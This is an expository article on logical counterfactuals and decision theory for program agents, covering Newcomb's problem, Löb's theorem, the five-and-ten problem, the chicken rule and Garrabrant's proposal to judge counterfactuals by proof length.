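# Logical counterfactuals defined by proof length

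## Why an agent has to ask what follows from a false mathematical statement

A logical counterfactual is a claim about what would be the case if a given mathematical statement, which may be provably false, were true. One example is "If 91 were prime, it would have no divisor between 1 and 91", since 91 is 7 times 13. Philosophers call a counterfactual a counterpossible when its "if" part could not have been true. Everyday counterfactuals are easier to make sense of. Someone who asks what would have happened if a glass had not fallen can picture a consistent course of events in which it stays on the table. There is no consistent story in which 91 is prime, so it is hard to say what would make one answer about that case better than another.

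Much of the recent interest in this question comes from decision theory, the study of how to choose well, and especially from researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley and contributors to the online forum LessWrong. They often model an agent as a computer program. A program's output is a mathematical fact, so an agent that considers an option it will reject has to reason from a false mathematical statement. In 2015 one of these researchers, Scott Garrabrant, suggested that proof length could separate the genuine consequences of such a statement from the accidental ones. Two short programs show the difficulty he wanted to get around.

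### The agent and the universe as programs

The agent is a program, A(), that returns a number representing an action. The universe is a program, U(), that calls A() wherever the agent's behaviour affects the outcome and returns a number, the utility, that measures how good the outcome is. Neither program takes input or uses randomness. A() has access to its own source code and that of U() through a programming trick called quining.

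Newcomb's problem, a puzzle that goes back to a 1969 paper by the philosopher Robert Nozick, fits this mould. An agent faces two boxes. The first holds $1,000. The second holds $1,000,000 if a very good predictor expected the agent to take only the second box, and nothing otherwise. The agent can take the second box alone (action 1) or both (action 2). Slepnev (2011), in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, turns the puzzle into a program along these lines:

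```
U():
    small = 1000
    big   = 1000000 if A() = 1, otherwise 0
    if A() = 1:  return big
    otherwise:   return small + big
```

U() calls A() twice, first to predict the agent's choice and then to have the agent make it. Both calls run the same program, so the prediction cannot be wrong. An agent that returns 1 gets $1,000,000, and one that returns 2 gets $1,000.

Suppose A() returns 1 after comparing the two actions. To compare them, it had to work out what U() would return if A() returned 2. But "A() = 2" is a false mathematical statement, like "91 is prime". Anyone can disprove it by running the code, which returns 1, and turning a record of the run into a proof.

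Causal decision theory, the standard academic account, avoids the impossible supposition by treating the rejected option as a physical event. It changes the agent's act and holds fixed whatever the act does not cause. In the program above, this means overwriting the second call to A() while the first keeps its value. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) shows the problem with this when two copies of one program play a Prisoner's Dilemma. Both get 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, and a lone defector gets 3 while the other player gets 0. A causal reasoner assigns the copy some fixed probability p of cooperating, calculates an expected payoff of 2p for cooperating and 2p + 1 for defecting, and so defects whatever p is. The calculation depends on cases in which one copy cooperates and the other defects, which cannot occur. Soares and Fallenstein conclude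 that the agent should vary the output of the algorithm wherever in the world it runs, which means using a logical counterfactual.

In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz questions whether the supposition has to be a mathematical falsehood. Discussing a closely related theory by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, he asks why the agent should not instead suppose "I am the kind of agent who chooses this option here". That statement is contingent, since some possible agents do choose the option. For programs, the nearest equivalent is to replace A() with another program and run the universe again. Benson-Tilsen (2014), in *UDT with Known Search Order*, grants that this gives the right evaluations in a universe that responds only to the action taken. But the agent has to know where the replacement goes. As Slepnev remarks in the discussion under his post, the agent does not receive U() neatly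 divided into itself and everything else. The predictor might run a rewritten program that shares no line with A() and always agrees with it. The agent then has to deduce the agreement from the code, which means drawing consequences from "A() = 2" again. Schwarz's question remains a fair one for agents in simpler surroundings.

### Two ready-made meanings of "if"

The standard "if" in logic, the material conditional, makes "if P then Q" false when P is true and Q is false, and true in every other case. This works well for mathematics but is useless to an agent comparing its options, because once A() returns 1, every sentence that begins "if A() = 2" is true. When the agent takes only one box, it is true that if it takes both boxes it gets $1,000, that if it takes both boxes it gets nothing, and, in Slepnev's example, that if it takes both boxes Santa appears.

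Requiring proof instead of mere truth does not help either. In classical logic, a contradiction implies every statement, a rule called explosion. If the agent's axioms prove that A() does not return 2, then adding "A() = 2" to them produces a contradiction, so the axioms prove "if A() = 2 then U() = u" for every number u.

Another way to interpret "if" is as conditional probability, which evidential decision theory uses to evaluate actions. The probability of B given A is the probability of both divided by the probability of A. An agent that knows its own code well enough assigns probability zero to the actions it will not take, so for those actions the formula gives zero divided by zero, which is undefined.

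Leaving the agent slightly uncertain about what it will do avoids dividing by zero when it conditions on an action, but it can still lead the agent to misjudge that action. Soares and Fallenstein describe an agent that is almost certain to take a poor action and would take the best one only if cosmic rays hit its circuits. Conditional on taking the best action, the agent is damaged and would pay for an expensive reset, so the best action may well look worse than the poor one. The calculation reflects the circumstances that would lead the agent to take the action, which is the wrong basis for deciding whether to take it.

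### What arithmetic can prove about its own proofs

The most precisely defined agents in this literature still use the material conditional and try to avoid explosion in other ways. Understanding them requires four ideas from mathematical logic.

Peano Arithmetic, or PA, is the standard set of axioms for the natural numbers. The axioms cover zero, the next number, addition, multiplication and induction. PA can also express statements about agents that are programs, because programs are strings of symbols, numbers can encode strings, and the steps of a computation then become arithmetical relations. So "A() = 1" is a sentence of PA, and for an ordinary program that halts, PA proves the sentence that gives its actual output and refutes the alternatives.

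Proofs are strings of symbols too, so for any sentence φ there is another sentence of arithmetic that expresses that PA has a proof of φ. Logicians write it as □φ and read the box as "it is provable that". The sentence Con(PA) uses the box to express that PA is consistent, meaning it proves no contradiction. Consistency is weaker than soundness, which means that everything PA proves is true.

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem states that PA, if it is consistent, does not prove Con(PA).

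Löb's theorem is less famous but matters more here. The sentence □φ → φ means "if PA proves φ, then φ is true." Anyone who accepts the axioms of PA will accept this for every φ. By Löb's theorem, however, PA proves □φ → φ only if it also proves φ. Norrish calls this by far the weirdest result of his course in *Gödel II*, a set of university lecture slides.

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is a special case of Löb's theorem. Patrick LaVictoire's 2015 paper *An Introduction to Löb's Theorem in MIRI Research* shows this using 2 + 2 = 5. "PA does not prove 2 + 2 = 5" is logically equivalent to "if PA proves 2 + 2 = 5, then 2 + 2 = 5". If PA proved either statement, then by Löb's theorem it would also prove 2 + 2 = 5.

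Löb's theorem is easy to misread. *The Cartoon Guide to Löb's Theorem* poses a puzzle in which the theorem seems to imply that all unprovable statements are true, including 2 = 1. The puzzle's argument infers that φ is true from the truth of □φ → φ, but the theorem only lets us infer that φ is provable when □φ → φ is provable.

LaVictoire, quoted in MIRI's *New report* (2015), says Löb's theorem matters to an agent because it captures the basic kind of self-reference that arises when an algorithm treats its own output as part of the universe. A program that acts on proofs about itself can make a sentence true because PA proves it, and Löb's theorem applies in that situation.

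### An agent that searches for proofs

Slepnev (2010), in *What a reduction of “could” could look like*, describes the first of these agents. A() does three things:

1. It goes through all proofs up to some fixed maximum length and keeps every theorem of the form "if A() = a then U() = u".
2. It picks the theorem with the largest u.
3. It returns the a in that theorem.

In Newcomb's problem, two such theorems follow from the code of U() alone: "if A() = 1 then U() = 1000000" and "if A() = 2 then U() = 1000". The agent returns 1 and gets the million.

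Explosion does not ruin this, even though at least one of those theorems has a false premise, for a reason that Slepnev calls very weird. Suppose the search found a proof that A() does not return 2. A few more lines would then prove "if A() = 2 then U() = u" for some absurdly large u. The agent would pick that theorem and return 2, contradicting what PA had just proved. So if PA is consistent, and the length limit leaves room for those few extra lines, the search never finds such a proof, even though the rejected option is inconsistent with the code.

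Later versions are called updateless decision theory, or UDT, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009. A UDT agent chooses a whole policy, a rule from observations to actions, before it considers any observations. It evaluates each policy by supposing that its own algorithm outputs that policy. In the proof-search form that Soares and Fallenstein give, the agent goes through a list of outcomes from best to worst. For each outcome it checks each policy in turn, and it returns the first policy for which PA proves "if A() returns this policy, the outcome is this one". If it finds none, it returns a default. This algorithm defines a good choice, but nobody could run it, because checking whether a proof of any length exists requires a halting oracle, an imaginary device that determines at once whether a given program ever stops.

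There is also a modal version, which describes the agent and the universe with formulas of provability logic instead of programs. In this version, "A takes action a" is equivalent to a statement about which conditionals PA proves. A fixed-point theorem guarantees that such circular definitions have exactly one solution, up to provable equivalence, and one can calculate it without an oracle.

An agent that finds all the relevant proofs can still get a bad result. Soares and Fallenstein take an example from Slepnev in which a human and a UDT agent each write down a whole number from 0 to 10, and each receives the number of dollars they wrote if the two numbers add up to at most 10. The human has heard that the agent is a superb predictor and confidently writes 9. The agent simulates the human, sees the 9, and writes 1.

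Soares and Fallenstein's more basic worry arises when the algorithm evaluates a program other than itself. Suppose the program always returns Low, and the options High, Med and Low lead to utilities 3, 2 and 1. PA proves that this program does not return Med, and hence that if it returned Med, the utility would be 3. If the search checks Med before High, it names Med as the best choice. Soares and Fallenstein wonder what it could mean to ask what would happen if such a program "chose" High, and whether a rock with "Low" written on it counts as an agent.

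### The five-and-ten problem

An agent can fall for the same kind of theorem about itself. The standard illustration is a choice between a five-dollar bill and a ten-dollar bill, with nothing at stake except the money. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, a survey of the obstacles facing agents that are part of the world they act on, give an agent and a universe like these:

```
A():
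    search a very long time for a proof of
       "(if A() = 5 then U() = x) and (if A() = 10 then U() = y)"
       with x greater than y
    if the search succeeds:  return 5
    otherwise:               return 10

U():
    return A()
```

The universe pays out whatever the agent takes. Given enough time to search, the agent takes the 5, even though the search seems bound to fail, since 5 is not better than 10, and leave the agent to fall back on 10. Let P be the sentence "if A() = 5 then U() = 5, and if A() = 10 then U() = 0".

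1. Suppose PA proves P.
2. Then the search succeeds, because 5 is greater than 0, and A() returns 5.
3. U() therefore returns 5, which makes the first half of P true.
4. A() does not return 10, so the second half of P is a conditional with a false premise, and it is true as well.
5. So if PA proves P, then P is true. Steps 1 to 4 are elementary enough to carry out inside PA, which means that PA proves □P → P.
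6. By Löb's theorem, PA proves P. The search succeeds and the agent takes the 5.

The search is finite, so strictly the argument needs a variant of Löb's theorem for proofs of bounded length. Such a variant exists.

Demski and Garrabrant call the proof of P a spurious proof, though it contains no mistake. "If A() = 10 then U() = 0" is true of these two programs because the agent, having found the proof, did not take the ten dollars. Searching for longer does not help, since the agent finds the same proof. A little uncertainty about the situation often does not help either, because an agent that is 95 per cent sure it faces this problem can make the same argument about the case where it does.

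Demski and Garrabrant admit that they cheated slightly, because their agent returns 5 when it finds a proof and 10 by default. Benson-Tilsen derives the same failure for an agent that looks for an outcome for each action and takes the better one, but he marks steps that need an extra assumption. The agent must know the order in which it searches, and in particular that a proof of "if A() = 10 then U() = 0", if there is one, comes before any proof that 10 leads to something else. Without that knowledge the derivation fails. If it succeeded, an equally good derivation would show that the agent takes the 10.

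Whether an agent is exposed to this problem also depends on what it has to compare. Fallenstein (2013) points out in *The 5-and-10 problem and the tiling agents formalism* that an agent which acts as soon as it can prove that some action achieves its goal is safe, because it relies only on a conditional whose premise it makes true. A maximising agent has to rely on conditionals about the actions it rejects. So does an agent that abandons a fallback option only for something provably better, and Fallenstein shows that even this agent can end up choosing the 5 through the same reasoning.

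Having the agent search through short proofs first works in the problem as stated, because the proofs that taking 5 yields 5 and taking 10 yields 10 are about as short as proofs get. Slepnev (2012), in *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT*, explains why one should not rely on this. In his example, a universe yields 5 for action 1 and 10 for anything else, and a separate program supplies the agent with proofs. The agent checks each proof and, if it is valid and shows some action to be best, takes that action. The supplier looks only for a proof that action 1 yields 5 and every alternative yields at most 5. By the same argument from Löb's theorem, that statement is provable, so the agent takes action 1 and gets 5.

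Slepnev then changes the universe so that it performs a long, pointless calculation before paying out the 10. The genuine proof that the other action is better now has to include that calculation. The spurious proof doesn't need to, because the calculation is in a branch of the program that never runs, so the spurious proof stays about as long as before. A preference for short proofs would then lead the agent to the spurious one. Slepnev adds that if the long calculation ends in a payment of 0, action 1 really is best, and the agent may still choose it because of a spurious proof.

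### Playing chicken with the universe

The best-known repair comes from Vladimir Nesov, and Slepnev (2011) worked it into a full agent. The agent first checks whether its formal system proves, for some action a, that A() does not return a. If so, it immediately returns a. Otherwise, it finds, for each action a, a utility u such that the system proves "if A() = a then U() = u", and takes the action with the highest u. The first step is called "playing chicken with the universe", or the chicken rule. Like the UDT algorithm above, this agent uses a halting oracle to determine whether a proof exists.

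In Newcomb's problem, the system proves that taking one box yields 1,000,000. Suppose it also proved that taking one box yields 42. Together, the two conditionals imply that A() does not return 1. By the chicken rule, the agent would then immediately return 1, so the system would have proved something false. A sound system therefore proves only one utility for each action, the one that follows from the definition of U(). The rule thus prevents the system from proving "if A() = a then U() = u" by first proving "A() does not return a". The agent is still deterministic, but its own formal system cannot prove which action it will take.

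Benson-Tilsen asks whether a gentler method would work. He considers agents that go through the possible utilities for each action in a fixed, known order, and finds that the agent's choice depends only on the true utility of each action and the utility it looks for first. The only order that guarantees the best available action, whatever the payoffs are, starts from the highest possible utility for every action. This is the chicken rule in another form, because a proof that the agent will not take some action would immediately make that action look as good as possible, and the agent would take it or an equally attractive one. The result also explains why versions of UDT that work down from the best outcome, including modal UDT, don't need a separate chicken rule.

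Benson-Tilsen is not happy with the result, because the agent protects itself by sabotaging its own self-knowledge, and it is unclear whether an agent that could edit its own code would keep the clause. The rule also carries over badly to agents that use probabilities. The direct analogue is to immediately take any action that has probability zero, but this may only give such actions an infinitesimal probability. Five-and-ten is also not the only trap. In a later puzzle called Troll Bridge, a Löbian argument keeps an agent from crossing a bridge that it could have crossed safely.

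For agents that learn, *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* describes random exploration as the counterpart of the chicken rule. The agent occasionally takes each action unpredictably and so collects real data on what follows. But these data are about unpredictable acts, and the agent has to decide on a predictable one. Demski and Garrabrant illustrate the difference with an applicant for a security guard job whose interviewer can read the applicant's source code. A single random theft may well benefit the applicant, because nobody could have foreseen it, but an applicant who steals habitually won't get the job.

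### What a better theory would have to settle

All the agents so far are logically omniscient or close to it, meaning that they know all or nearly all of what follows from their axioms. Soares and Fallenstein note that a real reasoner can know the laws of logic and a program's complete source code and still not know what the program outputs. This is logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about mathematical statements that comes from limited time to reason and would remain even after observing everything. Benson-Tilsen hoped that a theory of logical uncertainty might offer a coherent way to reason about a computation doing something other than what it does. Demski and Garrabrant are more cautious, because an agent that is not omniscient may still work out its own action and then face the same problem as an omniscient agent.

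In the longer version of a paper prepared for a 2015 conference on artificial general intelligence, Soares and Fallenstein described what they wanted from a theory of logical counterfactuals. If we suppose that A() returns something it does not return, the theory should determine what happens to every other algorithm. Exact copies of A() are the easy case, though even a copy may be written in another programming language or deliberately obfuscated. The theory should also cover algorithms that do what A() does 80 per cent of the time, and other agents that act on a rough model of A() without containing it. Finally, it should determine which laws of logic fail under the supposition, and how that failure does or does not affect other statements. Soares and Fallenstein were not sure that these questions had answers, or even that they were meaningful.

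Slepnev wrote in 2011 that nobody could say exactly what makes a "silly" counterfactual different from a "serious" one. One of the first commenters on his post asked whether a silly one might be recognizable by its proofs, because the quickest way to prove it is to refute its premise.

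## What the length of a proof measures and what it depends on

The commenter's idea depends on explosion adding little to the length of a proof. Pudlák's handbook chapter *The Lengths of Proofs* (1998) lists a standard set of axiom schemes for logic that includes ¬A → (A → B). Getting from a refutation of φ to "if φ then ψ" takes only an instance of this scheme and one inference step. So no conditional that starts from φ needs a proof much longer than the shortest refutation of φ, and a conditional with a far shorter proof has one that doesn't pass through the refutation.

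Another scheme on the list is (A → B) → ((A → ¬B) → ¬A). It turns proofs of "if φ then ψ" and "if φ then not ψ" into a refutation of φ that is barely longer than the two proofs together. So if the shortest refutation is long, at most one of these conditionals can have a very short proof. This favors using proof length to pick out one answer, but both facts are about proof lengths, which depend on several choices that have nothing to do with φ.

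### Counting symbols

LaVictoire, in *Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals Revisited*, writes d_S(φ) for the length of the shortest proof of φ from a set of axioms S, and sets it to infinity if S does not prove φ. Length here means the number of symbols in the written proof. Pudlák uses the same measure and notes how lengths combine:

d_S(ψ) ≤ d_S(φ) + d_S(φ → ψ) + |ψ| + c

Here |ψ| is the number of symbols in ψ, and c is a constant. The right-hand side is the total length of a proof of φ, a proof of φ → ψ, and ψ as the last line.

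Proof length could also be measured in lines instead of symbols. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, counts symbols because a three-line proof is not usefully short if its first line is too long for any physical computer to store. There is also a technical reason to count symbols. Only finitely many strings have n symbols or fewer, so a computer can in principle check all of them for a proof of a given sentence. A single line, however, can be arbitrarily long, and Pudlák cites a theorem by Samuel Buss that, for one version of a standard proof system, no algorithm can decide whether a given statement has a proof of at most n lines.

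### Proofs with a length limit

The statement "φ has a proof of at most n symbols" is a sentence of arithmetic, which Critch writes as □ₙφ. He uses it to prove the bounded form of Löb's theorem, which the five-and-ten argument needs when the agent's proof search has a length limit. The theorem concerns a statement p(k) about a number k, and a limit f(k) that grows fast enough with k. If the system proves that, for every k, p(k) is true whenever p(k) has a proof of at most f(k) symbols, then the system also proves p(k) for every k above some threshold.

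How fast f has to grow depends on how much longer a proof becomes when it is encoded as a number. Critch expects the increase to be proportional in real theorem provers. In that case, f only has to grow faster than the logarithm of k, which is roughly the number of symbols needed to write k.

Critch's main example is FairBot, a program that reads its opponent's source code before a Prisoner's Dilemma. FairBot looks for a proof of at most k symbols that the opponent will cooperate with it, cooperates if it finds one, and defects otherwise. For large k, FairBot cooperates with a copy of itself. If there were a proof of at most k symbols that the two cooperate, both would find it and cooperate. This conditional is the premise of the bounded theorem, which implies that they do cooperate. One would expect both searches to fail, because each program's choice depends on the other's, and Critch reports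 that none of the dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists he asked reached the right answer by a valid argument at first.

The same reasoning applies to unwanted self-fulfilling proofs, like the one in five-and-ten. A limit on proof length protects an agent from such a proof only if the limit is below the threshold.

### Notation, abbreviations and stored lemmas

Pudlák prefers the term "axiomatization" to "theory" when measuring proofs, because two lists of axioms with exactly the same theorems can give different shortest proofs of the same sentence.

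Proof length also depends on the notation for numbers. In the traditional language of PA, the numeral for 5 is SSSSS0, where S means "the number after". Writing "U() = 1000000", the better outcome in Newcomb's problem, takes more than a million symbols in this notation, and writing "U() = 1000" takes about a thousand. An agent that compared proof lengths might then choose differently if someone restated the prizes in cents. Binary numerals, which Critch uses, nearly remove this effect, because a million takes 20 binary digits and a thousand takes 10. Critch also lets a proof define abbreviations, so a long expression has to appear in full only once.

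Restricting the form of a proof can affect its length far more. The cut rule, found in many proof systems, lets a proof use a lemma that does not appear in the conclusion. Every theorem of pure first-order logic has a proof without cuts, but that proof may be much longer. Pudlák gives a sequence of sentences in which the nth sentence has a proof with cuts whose length grows only polynomially with n, but any proof without cuts needs at least as many lines as a tower of exponentials whose height grows with n.

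Mathematicians also keep useful theorems and reuse them. A reader commenting on *Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals Revisited* points out that this is a problem for counterfactuals based on proof length, because adding Gödel's second incompleteness theorem or Löb's theorem to the axioms shortens many proofs without changing which sentences are provable. In the reader's five-and-ten example, the inconsistency in supposing that the agent gets 10 is much easier to spot if Gödel's theorem is already available.

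Suppose the shortest refutation of φ has 10,000 symbols, 9,800 of which prove a general theorem. A conditional from φ with a 500-symbol proof then looks like a genuine consequence, because its proof is much shorter than the refutation. If the agent stores the theorem as an axiom, the refutation takes only a little over 200 symbols, and by explosion so does a proof of any conditional from φ. The agent can then no longer use proof length to tell genuine consequences from conditionals that follow only by explosion, even though its axioms already implied the theorem.

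### Stronger systems and much shorter proofs

Moving to a stronger logic can shorten a proof beyond anything that better notation could achieve. Ketland (2005), in *Some more curious inferences*, presents an example by the logician George Boolos, which looks like this with "+ 1" for "the next number":

```
f(n, 1) = 2
f(1, x + 1) = f(1, x) + 2
f(n + 1, x + 1) = f(n, f(n + 1, x))
D(1)
if D(x), then D(x + 1)
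Therefore: D(f(5, 5))
```

The property D holds of 1 and passes from each number to the next, so it holds of every positive whole number, including f(5, 5). In second-order logic, which allows statements about sets of things as well as about the things themselves, the proof takes less than a page. It defines the set of everything reachable from 1 in steps of one, and shows that f of any two members is also a member. First-order logic cannot express that definition. A first-order proof has to build up towards f(5, 5) in steps, and Boolos estimated that it would need at least f(4, 4) symbols. That number is a tower of more than 64,000 twos, each one the exponent of the two below it.

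Ketland also gives everyday cases, such as the fact that if 100 people each live in one of the 99 houses in a street, at least two of them share a house. The proof takes a few lines if it can refer to numbers, sets and functions. If it can refer only to people and houses, Ketland expects the shortest first-order proof to have more than 100 million symbols.

Kurt Gödel stated the general result, now known as his speed-up theorem, in 1936. It concerns a hierarchy in which first-order arithmetic is about numbers, second-order arithmetic also covers sets of numbers, third-order arithmetic adds sets of those sets, and so on. For any computable function g, however fast it grows, every level has infinitely many theorems whose shortest proof is longer than g(l), where l is the length of their shortest proof one level up. In *Gödel and the Lengths of Proofs*, Buss (2021) notes that Gödel measured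 length in lines and never gave a proof of the theorem. Mostowski in 1952, and Ehrenfeucht and Mycielski in 1971, proved it for length measured in symbols. Buss (1994), in *On Gödel's theorems on lengths of proofs I*, gave the first publicly known proof for length measured in lines.

For each particular n, PA proves the sentence "PA has no proof of a contradiction with n symbols or fewer", even though it does not prove Con(PA). Buss reports bounds by Harvey Friedman and Pudlák on the length of the shortest such proofs. In the sharpest form of these bounds, the length grows at least as fast as n/(log n)² and at most in proportion to n. With Con(PA) as an extra axiom, each of these sentences follows in a few steps, and most of the proof's length comes from writing down n.

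So an agent that assumes the consistency of PA and an agent that works in PA alone may disagree widely about which proofs are short. Extending a system can shorten proofs even when it adds no new theorems about numbers. Ketland mentions ACA₀, a second-order extension of PA that proves exactly the same arithmetical sentences, some with vastly shorter proofs. Anyone who defines counterfactuals by proof length has to specify the proof system or, as Garrabrant did in 2015, deliberately leave it open.

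### Why polynomial equivalence is not enough

Proof theorists usually disregard smaller differences. A system Q polynomially simulates a system P if, for some fixed polynomial p, every theorem with a proof of n symbols in P has a proof of at most p(n) symbols in Q. If P also simulates Q, the two are polynomially equivalent. Reckhow and Cook showed that several textbook systems for classical propositional logic, including natural deduction and the sequent calculus with the cut rule, are polynomially equivalent (cited in Jeřábek 2024, *A simplified lower bound for implicational logic*).

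This is good news for complexity theory, where the main question is whether proofs grow polynomially or exponentially. It is much less help in comparing two particular proofs. Suppose that P and Q are equivalent with p(n) = n², and that the shortest proofs have these invented lengths:

| Sentence | Length in P | Length in Q |
|---|---|---|
| If φ, then U() = 10 | 100 | 2,020 |
| If φ, then U() = 0 | 2,020 | 100 |
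| φ is false | 2,000 | 2,000 |

In each system, the longer conditional has a proof that refutes φ and then uses explosion. No length in either column exceeds the square of the length beside it, so this pattern is consistent with polynomial equivalence. Yet an agent using P would conclude that φ leads to a utility of 10, while one using Q would conclude that it leads to 0.

Polynomial equivalence protects the verdict when the gap grows faster than any polynomial, but this applies to a whole family of sentences. Suppose the nth conditional in a family takes n symbols to prove in P, and refuting its premise takes 2ⁿ. In Q, the conditional takes at most n² symbols and the refutation at least 2^(n/2). For n = 10, these bounds are 100 and 32, so the gap may vanish. For n = 30, they are 900 and 32,768, so a large gap must remain. An agent making a single decision has only one member of such a family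 to go by. Donald Hobson, another contributor to this line of work, plans to deal with the dependence by averaging over equivalent theories.

### Finding short proofs and ruling them out

A short proof can still be very hard to find. With an alphabet of 30 symbols, there are more than 10¹⁴⁷ strings of 100 symbols, and an agent that searches by brute force tries them one by one.

When S is PA, no algorithm can return d_S(φ) for every sentence φ. Such an algorithm would return infinity exactly when PA does not prove φ, so it would decide provability in PA, which is undecidable. If PA refutes a premise, however, a search through proofs in order of length eventually finds the refutation, and because of explosion it also finds a proof of every conditional from that premise. But the agent may not know how long the search will take, because, as Pudlák notes, no computable function of a sentence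 bounds the size of its shortest proof.

A search for a proof of at most n symbols always ends, but it may still be impractical. In a 1956 letter to John von Neumann, Gödel asked how quickly the best possible machine could tell whether a formula has a proof of n symbols. He thought it entirely possible that the time grows only in proportion to n or n². Buss points out that this would mean P = NP, so computers could quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check. He argues against Gödel's guess, reasoning that mathematical discovery is inherently difficult for both people and machines.

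A more modest aim is to find some proof reasonably fast whenever a short one exists. A proof system for propositional logic is automatable if an algorithm can find a proof of any tautology in time polynomial in the length of its shortest proof. Atserias and Müller showed that even Resolution, a simple proof system, is not automatable unless P = NP, as Davis and Robere (2026) report in *Res(log) Proves Bounded-Depth Frege Lower Bounds*.

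The argument uses formulas that mean "F has a short refutation in Resolution". If some assignment of true and false to its variables makes F true, then F has no refutation, and Resolution has a short proof of this. If no assignment does, then either F has a short refutation or Resolution needs an extremely long proof to show that it has none. A fast proof finder would finish quickly only when F can be true, so it would show whether F can be true, which is as hard to determine as any question in NP.

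An agent with limited time will therefore often know only the shortest proof it has found so far. That is enough to show that a conditional has a short proof. But the comparison also requires that the premise has no short refutation, which is much harder to show. In 1998, Pudlák wrote that logicians could prove lower bounds on proof length only for artificial statements, or for natural ones in very weak systems. In 2024, Jeřábek still knew of no lower bound better than quadratic for unrestricted Frege systems, which are ordinary axiomatic systems for propositional logic.

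Davis and Robere made some progress on a related question, whether a proof system can prove lower bounds on the length of its own proofs. They consider the false claim that n + 1 pigeons fit into n holes without sharing, which generalizes Ketland's housing example. Res(log), a limited system, can prove that this claim has no refutation below a certain exponential length in a family of stronger systems that contain Res(log), as long as each line stays fairly short. To their knowledge, Res(log) is the first propositional system that can prove strong lower bounds on its own proofs. Whether proof systems can do this in general remains open.

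In PA, any proof that φ has no refutation of n symbols or fewer must have a length that grows almost as fast as n, so an agent that works in PA cannot use a short proof to certify that a refutation is long. This follows from the bounds that Buss reports and an argument in *Ruling Out Short Proofs of Unprovable Sentences is Hard* (2023), which again uses explosion. A proof of a contradiction in slightly fewer than t symbols would give a proof of any chosen sentence in t symbols, so ruling out a t-symbol proof of that sentence also rules out the contradiction. The paper is about unprovable sentences, but this step works just as well for the negation of an agent's premise.

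It is also debatable whether counterfactuals should depend on the length of a refutation or on the difficulty of finding it. Naive set theory assumed that every property defines a set, which leads quickly to Russell's paradox, a contradiction about the set of all sets that are not members of themselves. LaVictoire remarks that mathematicians nevertheless reasoned mostly coherently from the theory's axioms until they noticed the paradox, and that his proof-length measure does not account for this. One of his readers suggests measuring the distance to a contradiction relative to a particular search algorithm, so that a contradiction is far away for a reasoner who is slow to find it. Two agents with the same axioms but different search methods could then disagree about what would follow from the same false statement.

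## The first conjecture: a short proof marks a genuine consequence

At a MIRI workshop on decision theory on 4–6 May 2015, Garrabrant proposed a test based on proof length. Let φ be a supposition and ψ a possible consequence of it. He conjectured that if the shortest proof of φ → ψ is much shorter than the shortest proof of ¬φ, then ψ is a "legitimate counterfactual consequence" of φ. Most participants thought this could not be right, but after many failed attempts to find a counterexample, they started calling it the "trolljecture".

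The reasoning is that a proof much shorter than any refutation of φ cannot rely on explosion. If refuting φ takes 10,000 symbols and PA proves φ → ψ in 200, the short proof presumably uses a real connection between φ and ψ.

The "presumably" is a large assumption, because a short proof might avoid explosion and still be misleading. A short proof can also ignore φ altogether, which is harmless. For example, PA proves "if φ, then 2 + 2 = 4" by proving that 2 + 2 = 4, and it seems right that 2 + 2 would still be 4 if φ were true. The counterexamples that Sam Eisenstat and Benja Fallenstein soon produced are more serious, and involve agents that reason about the consistency of their own axioms.

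Eisenstat's *A counterexample to an informal conjecture on proof length and logical counterfactuals* compares φ → ψ with φ → ¬ψ instead of with ¬φ. The two comparisons give the same result when the difference in length is large. If the shortest proofs of φ → ψ, φ → ¬ψ and ¬φ have lengths s, t and r, then t lies roughly between r − s and r, because a proof of ¬φ yields φ → ¬ψ, and the two conditionals together prove ¬φ. In the example, this puts t between 9,800 and 10,000. Eisenstat's version makes it easier to see that the choice is between ψ and ¬ψ, and that ψ is chosen because φ → ¬ψ is so much harder to prove.

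One reader noticed that the conjecture suits an agent reasoning about itself. An agent that follows the chicken rule can prove what follows from each action but never finds the longer proof that would rule the action out.

### Three terms that Garrabrant left undefined

Garrabrant did not define "legitimate counterfactual consequence", "much shorter" or "length of the shortest proof", and he saw no way to define them that would preserve the spirit of the conjecture.

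He could not define "legitimate consequence" because nobody knew how to. A definition, he wrote, would solve many open problems in decision theory and logical uncertainty. He used the phrase for something people have intuitions about, and gave examples in the hope that his readers had the same thing in mind.

Garrabrant could easily have defined "much shorter", but most definitions seemed arbitrary to him. A less arbitrary option was to claim only that the conjecture holds for some computable function f, where a proof of length x counts as much shorter than anything longer than f(x). But a single pair of sentences could then hardly ever refute the conjecture. If someone found a false verdict with proofs of 100 and 10,000 symbols, this would rule out f(x) = 2x, but a defender could switch to f(x) = 1,000x. Garrabrant wanted one pair to be enough, so he suggested reading "much shorter" as "half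 as long" and reconsidering if a counterexample turned up. Eisenstat found a pair that rules out every f, because the rival conditional has no proof at all.

Garrabrant deliberately did not specify a proof system for "length of the shortest proof". He wanted to exclude cases in which PA cannot prove the rival conditional φ → ¬ψ but a stronger system proves it very quickly, and people reject ψ as a consequence because of that quick proof. This is reasonable, since a limit on what PA can prove shouldn't count against an idea about proofs in general. But it also lets a defender explain away counterexamples, which the decision about "much shorter" was meant to prevent. The defender can always say that another system would have given the right answer.

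### Fast algorithms and empty boxes

Garrabrant took his first example from complexity theory. 3SAT is the problem of deciding whether a logical formula of a certain simple form can be true. A fast algorithm for 3SAT would give a fast algorithm for every problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions computers can quickly check. "3SAT is in P" means that 3SAT has a fast algorithm, so "P = NP" is a legitimate consequence of it and "P ≠ NP" is not. Garrabrant holds that this is so whether or not P equals NP.

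Proof length gives the same answer. If 3SAT is in P, no proof from sound axioms refutes the supposition, and the textbook proof that it implies P = NP is enough. Now suppose that P ≠ NP and that PA can prove it, but only with an enormous proof. PA then also proves "if 3SAT is in P, then P ≠ NP", by proving P ≠ NP and ignoring the premise. This conditional can't have a much shorter proof, because combining that proof with the textbook proof that the same premise implies P = NP would refute the premise. Since 3SAT is in NP, this would give a short proof of P ≠ NP, and by assumption there isn't one. So only the textbook conditional meets the condition.

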